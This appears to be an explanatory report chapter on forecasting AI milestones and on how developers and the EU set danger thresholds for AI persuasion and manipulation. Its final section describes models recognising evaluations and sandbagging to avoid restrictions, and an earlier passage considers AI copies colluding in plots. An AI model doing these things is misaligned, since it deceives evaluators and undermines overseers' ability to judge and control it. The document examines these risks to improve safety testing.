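Other forecasters define a superhuman worker by its speed compared with the best people. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about very fast AI progress, does this for a "superhuman coder". An AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. On average, these agents must complete the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers would run 3,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer, which would be like gaining 90,000 copies of that engineer.

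This definition states the comparison group, the margin and the cost, but it is very demanding. A system that was only ten times as fast as the best engineer would not meet it, although most people would call that system superhuman. The definition also covers carrying out experiments but not thinking of them or deciding which to run. Those skills may matter more to the pace of research.

*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* gives median dates of 2028, 2030 and 2033 from different forecasters. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* found the scenario's title odd, since nobody's median was 2027. The reply was that 2027 was roughly each forecaster's most likely single year. A forecaster can consider 2027 more likely than any other year and still think that the coder will probably arrive later. A published date is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster says whether it is a median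 or a most likely year.

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Less than a year later, the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months before that update, the highest chance any of them gave it of arriving before 2029 was 50%.

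They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This definition covers choosing experiments, so it is less likely than the coder definition to miss the ability that matters. But it is harder to settle, because no company is likely to have to choose between the two teams, and outsiders would have to rely on what its managers said they would do.

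The evidence for the new date is also partly a matter of judgment. It comes mainly from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

### Whether forecasters expect too little

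In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. The largest miss was on when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054. OpenAI announced an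 AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Other reviews rate forecasters more favorably. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The result was 40.7%. The survey's forecast for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 percentage points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey some six years later and judged the experts' forecasts "just right" overall. AI 2027's numerical predictions were too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.

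Todd's finding may not apply to novels, diplomacy or government. Most of the forecasts concern test scores and revenue, because people can score those. Developers can also train systems on tasks with automatic scoring, so progress may be fastest where forecasts are easiest to check. The misses may not be independent either. Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because Todd was unsure that the faster trend since 2024 would last, and other forecasters may have made the same mistake. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

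Customers pay for work that is hard to score as well as work that is easy to score, so fast revenue growth is some evidence that AI is broadly useful. Mathematics is also a reason for caution about assuming that progress will stop at a boundary. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, but AI went from one to the other quickly. Mathematicians can check a proof, though, so this doesn't show that AI will make similar progress at things nobody can check.

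Tadepalli thinks persuasion is useful evidence because it is a rare "fuzzy" task on which researchers can compare experiments with real-world results. AI systems became much more persuasive in conversations but had no visible effect on the midterms, and Tadepalli sees this as a reason to doubt that test results will carry over to other fuzzy tasks. But the midterms mostly tested whether AI could get voters' attention.

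Todd's record is therefore a good reason to expect faster progress than most people forecast on tasks with automatic scoring, but a weaker reason to expect a great AI novel sooner. Forecasters may also have started correcting their own errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP's members raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the following spring. Adjusting those forecasts upwards for past errors may therefore make the same correction twice.

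### Rewriting a vague forecast

Consider the forecast "AI will be a better novelist than any human by 2030". Three questions could replace it, each with a deadline of 31 December 2029:

1. Will one AI system's novels win at least 15 of 20 blind comparisons with new novels by 20 different winners of the Booker or Pulitzer Prize? A majority of seven novelists and critics decides each comparison.
2. Will a similar panel prefer ten new stories by one AI system to ten by each of the three living writers whom its members had named as the best? The judges read each set of ten as a collection, without knowing who wrote it.
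3. Will a novel that names an AI system as its only author spend four weeks on the New York Times hardcover fiction list?

The published results of a preregistered experiment would settle each of the first two questions, and the newspaper's list would settle the third. In the experiments, nobody may edit the AI's text or choose among its drafts.

If the AI and the prizewinners were equally good, the AI would win 15 or more of the 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time. It could still pass by beating typical prizewinners and losing to the best, so the second question compares it with the best writers individually. That question also tests whether the AI can produce varied work. It is limited to short stories because few leading novelists could write several new novels before the deadline. The third question measures success in the market, so it deliberately includes the effects of readers'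 prejudice and publishers' marketing.

The first two questions also need a rule for what happens if nobody pays for the experiments. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that someone will run the first experiment and a 60% chance that AI will win if they do. If the answer counts as "no" when nobody runs it, the right forecast is 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, which is low mostly because of doubt about funding. It is better to cancel the question if nobody runs the experiment, so that the forecast is 60%, and to ask separately whether the experiment will happen.

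Someone who expects AI to write superb novels but readers to be hostile to them would give the first question a high probability and the third a low one. Someone who expects popular but formulaic AI thrillers would do the opposite. Both might have given the original forecast a 50% chance, which would have hidden their disagreement.

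## Setting danger thresholds for open-ended abilities

A developer with a finished model must use whatever evidence exists to decide whether to release it, whereas forecasters can cancel a question if nobody runs the experiment that would settle it. Many developers base the release decision on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they require added safeguards.

Shah and colleagues describe how this works at Google DeepMind. The developer works out how someone could cause severe harm with a model, which abilities that would take, and what test score would indicate those abilities. If a model scores lower, the developer can argue that it is safe because it can't cause that harm. If it scores higher, the developer adds safeguards, such as monitoring for misuse, restricting access or guarding the model against theft. Preparing safeguards takes time, so the developer has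 to start before there is clear evidence that any model is dangerous.

### How developers and the EU word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously. It set four levels of persuasive ability, based on what kind of human persuasion a model could match at almost no cost.

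| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Match a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Match typical human persuasion, such as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person | The effect would be like hiring many cheap workers of moderate skill |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
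| Critical | Persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest | This would be a "superhuman persuasive threat", able to control states and extract secrets |

OpenAI would release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing any model that still rated Critical with them. OpenAI described the levels as speculative.

Current systems are hard to place on this scale. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary people moved attitudes by 4.7 points and AI moved them 8.2 points more than that, so AI is clearly past the conversational example of Medium. Whether it has reached High is unknown, because nobody has measured how far a country-wide change agent would move a stranger in a 14-minute chat. It is a long way from Critical, since only 48% of the listeners who began by opposing the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared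 with 24–34% for the human groups, and agreeing had no consequences for them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its Critical threshold for persuasion at the ability to persuade almost anyone to act against their interest. No human can do this, so a system could be far better than the best human persuaders without being Critical. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thought the framework's Critical thresholds were generally too high.

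OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached the Medium level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria and many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead take steps such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse.

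OpenAI's decision depends heavily on what counts as harm. A manipulated election may kill nobody, and the harm is hard to put in dollars. The "net new" criterion is less of an obstacle. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously achieve it at that scale or for that cost, so cheap mass persuasion might qualify. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among its "research categories", the possible dangers it studies but does not formally track.

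Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction five months later, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. Under the April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and would be reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The definition uses a world without generative AI as its baseline and doesn't mention human ability.

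Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of a model that reaches it, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. The 2026 version introduced lower warning levels for some other dangers, but not for manipulation.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced models who follow the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. European Partnership for Democracy (2025) defines manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

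Developers write their own thresholds. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must justify the risk tiers they choose, describe the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The European Commission could enforce the underlying rules from August 2026, according to the timetable in Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

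The code brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how OpenAI meets its legal obligations, has three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. Monitoring lets a company observe real attempts at manipulation, but it can't help the company decide whether to release a model, and it doesn't work if the company publishes the model for anyone to run on their own computers.

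Developers who have signed the code are still working out what to test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that their taskforce has discussed how to define realistic scenarios, such as manipulation through chatbots or widely distributed AI content.

### The argument for waiting until AI is superhuman

It is tempting to set the threshold for persuasion and political scheming at "better than any human". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

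1. Humans already persuade, deceive and plot against one another.
2. Society copes with the best of them.
3. So AI creates a new danger only when it becomes better than the best humans.

The first premise is plainly true. The second is only partly true, since some demagogues have taken over countries. Even if we accept both, the conclusion doesn't follow. Society may cope with skilled persuaders partly because they are few, expensive and busy.

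A fraud that works on one target in 1,000 and takes £2,000 from each victim would earn an average of £2 per conversation. If each conversation costs £5 of a human fraudster's time, the fraud loses money. An AI that is no more persuasive but costs 5p per conversation would make an average profit of £1.95, and a million conversations would produce 1,000 new victims. OpenAI recognised this in 2023 when it compared a Medium model to a cheap workforce. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that AI removes the shortage of human workers that used to limit scams and disinformation.

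Copies of an AI system may also cooperate more reliably than human conspirators. If each member of a plot independently has a 1% chance of going to the police, a plot with 100 members stays secret 37% of the time and one with 500 members less than 1% of the time. Copies of one model would not decide independently, so if one is willing to take part, the others probably are too. This can also help defenders, because every copy may refuse if the developer has trained the model to refuse, and one intercepted conversation may reveal how all the copies work.

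Access to private data is another advantage that doesn't depend on skill. An average persuader who has read someone's messages knows what that person fears and whom they trust, and may have material for blackmail. Stolen secrets could add much more than personalisation alone, which may add little. In the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4's personalised arguments did no better than a neutral text.

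Other critics accept that the danger begins when AI overtakes humans but deny that AI has to be far ahead. Elections and fundraising drives are contests, so a slight advantage can decide the outcome, and small advantages add up over many encounters. A slight lead is also the hardest to detect. If developers wait for proof that a system is superhuman, the system may win such contests for some time before they have that proof.

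Defenders of waiting can reply that attention and trust will remain scarce even if persuasion becomes very cheap. At the response rate in the texting campaign described earlier, even a very persuasive chatbot would shift the vote by only about 0.2 points. A million copies of a canvasser would also compete with one another for people's attention, and people who receive 50 persuasive messages a day may stop believing any of them.

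This reply works well for mass politics but poorly for fraud, which can make a profit even if 999 people in 1,000 ignore it. It also fails for decision-makers who consult an AI system every day, because the system already has their attention and probably some of their trust. Kalla found that a chatbot's hidden persuasion had little effect on ordinary users' views of economic policy, but we can't infer from that what would happen if a minister asked a chatbot which treaty to sign.

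The case for waiting is therefore weak as a general rule. Danger depends on cost, scale and access as well as skill, so a system could become dangerous while it was still a mediocre persuader. But people have limited attention, which gives developers a reason not to treat every persuasive chatbot as a threat to democracy.

### Watching for strategic ability

If AI could cause a catastrophe without being better than humans at everything, developers may need to watch for a narrower set of abilities. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on an AI safety forum, proposes watching for agents that are "strategically superhuman", meaning better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. The relevant abilities include predicting how people and groups will behave, persuading them, building coalitions, and carrying out plans over several years. The best chief executives,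 military officers and statesmen typically have these abilities.

The post argues that AI agents won't threaten humanity's survival until they at least match humans at strategy, but probably will soon afterwards. Other abilities matter much less, because an agent that can't solve a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade someone who can. This is a good reason not to set the danger threshold at general superiority, since a system could fail many tests of general intelligence and still outmanoeuvre a government.

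One commenter on the post pointed out that humans will have AI advisers too, so the best human groups will keep improving and AI agents might never overtake them, however powerful the agents become. The author accepted that the standard would rise but expected AI agents to be able to copy most of the humans' improvements. Another commenter said that a brilliant strategist on a laptop, with hardly any money, would achieve little. The author replied that the definition already covers this, because an agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to act on its plans.

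That reply makes the definition more accurate but harder to use. Developers test a model before release, when it has no money, allies or reputation, and they can't know what users will later give it. They also can't compare the model with the best human groups at plans that take years, for the same reasons that they can't rank political strategists by election results. The author concedes that the idea is as vague as other milestones.

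Developers could still test parts of strategic ability, for example by giving an agent £1,000 and a month to run a small business, or asking it to negotiate with several people whose interests conflict. Two of their existing lists cover similar abilities. OpenAI studies "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, tricking people where necessary. The highest tier for loss of control in OpenAI's legal framework describes a model that surpasses leading experts on varied, open-ended projects and can gain resources while others try to stop it.

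Such tests would be most useful as early warnings about AI agents that pursue their own plans. They would miss cases where a human criminal supplies the strategy and the AI only has to hold the conversations.

### Human level, size of effect or total harm

Thresholds that refer to human ability, like OpenAI's in 2023, are easy to understand. But a model that is no more persuasive than an ordinary person could still be dangerous, because running many copies costs almost nothing. Such thresholds can also be too strict. AI has beaten champion debaters in typed conversation, and if OpenAI had counted this as High, its rules would have blocked the release of models that have had no visible effect on elections. Nobody can test a model against a country-wide change agent, because there are few such people and they don't work in 14-minute chats.

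A threshold based on effect size doesn't require choosing which humans to compare the AI with. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 participants. Some talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers measured changes in opinion and willingness to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

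Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its results were not close to the "alert threshold", which is meant to warn before a model reaches the critical level, so Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached that level. In separate analyses of conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than the older model, with no sign that they made it more effective. A threshold that counted such tactics could have caused a false alarm.

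The size of an effect also depends on the subject. A short video advertisement about college fees moved attitudes by 13.5 points in the study by Chen and colleagues, so a 10-point threshold on that issue would have classed it as dangerous. Results on one subject can be falsely reassuring about another. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarises nine studies by Google DeepMind with more than 10,000 people in Britain, America and India. The AI was least effective at manipulating people about health, and success in one area did not predict success in another.

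An average can also hide rare but serious effects. A model that completely convinces one listener in 100 to hand over their savings is much more dangerous than one that moves every listener one point closer to doing so on a 100-point scale, although both have the same average effect.

The most important quantity is the total harm that a model makes possible. A rough estimate is the number of people it would reach, times the share it would persuade, times the harm to each, minus the harm that would have happened without it. This accounts for both the low cost of copies and the limits on people's attention. Only the share persuaded is easy to measure in an experiment. If each of the three numbers multiplied could be wrong by a factor of ten, their product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

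Such a threshold can also be falsely reassuring because of what it counts. A fraud that took $2,000 from each of a million people would cost $2 billion, far less than the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The company's legal framework has a much lower limit of $1 billion or more than 50 deaths, but it covers only losses "arising from a single incident", and a million separate frauds might not count as one.

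Google DeepMind's level requires both a large effect and severe harm. This seems better than requiring either alone, because experiments can test for a large effect, and the harm requirement prevents a persuasive advertisement from triggering the level. Estimating the harm still depends on expert judgment. It would be sensible to set a fairly low threshold for measured effects and treat crossing it as a reason to estimate the harm rather than as proof of danger.

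Developers also need a rule for unclear test results. Google DeepMind adds safeguards if it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, and OpenAI says it has sometimes done the same. This reduces the risk of missing a dangerous model but leads to more false alarms. But tests of open-ended abilities can rarely rule out danger, so a developer who applied the rule strictly might have to restrict almost every capable model, including ones that help people stop smoking.

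### Why a low score may mislead

A low score is reassuring only if a dangerous model would probably have scored higher. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously manipulative. If the test catches 95% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one, a pass reduces the chance to about 1%. If the test catches only 60%, a pass reduces it only to about 9%.

One reason a test might miss a dangerous model is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers didn't draw out everything the model can do. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release. It therefore aims to test versions that hardly ever refuse a request, with the best available settings and supporting software. It also says testers should train the model further for the dangerous task if outsiders will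 be able to do so. Shah and colleagues write that a criminal may put in much more effort than the testers did.

Persuasion is especially sensitive to elicitation. Chen and colleagues found that an instruction that makes most models more persuasive can make another less so. Testers who try only one approach may therefore miss a better one, and because persuasion has no win condition, they have no clear sign that it exists.

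Testers also can't ethically try to talk volunteers into leaving their families or giving their savings to a stranger. In Google DeepMind's studies, the AI tried to influence simulated investments and people's preferences among dietary supplements. King says the company is exploring ethical ways to test higher-stakes subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be easier to influence. Linch reports that practitioners consider it difficult to draw out AI's full persuasive abilities in the laboratory, for practical and ethical reasons.

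Volunteers must also consent, which may put them on their guard, whereas real victims don't know that anyone is manipulating them. Testers can avoid harming people by using other AI systems as simulated listeners, but a model that fools a simulated pensioner might not fool a real one, and the reverse is possible. Records of real frauds and propaganda campaigns would provide more realistic evidence, but only after the harm had happened.

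Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Even the lowest tier for loss of control in OpenAI's legal framework includes models that can tell, if prompted, that they are being evaluated, and that may subtly underperform when instructed to. Models in the next tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, and the instructions in a persuasion test often make its purpose obvious anyway. The danger is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. It might have learned that high scores lead to restrictions, or its safety training might make it reluctant to manipulate people. Reluctance is good in a released model, but a thief may be able to remove it, so testers need to know what the model could do without it. People judging the results also need to be careful about asking the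 model to explain a low score, since a persuasive system may be able to mislead them.

OpenAI proposes responding to sandbagging by finding a way of testing that overcomes it, or else by assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored. In a multiple-choice exam, the upper bound is full marks. Testers can't say what the equivalent is for persuasion, because nobody knows how far a model could surpass the best humans.
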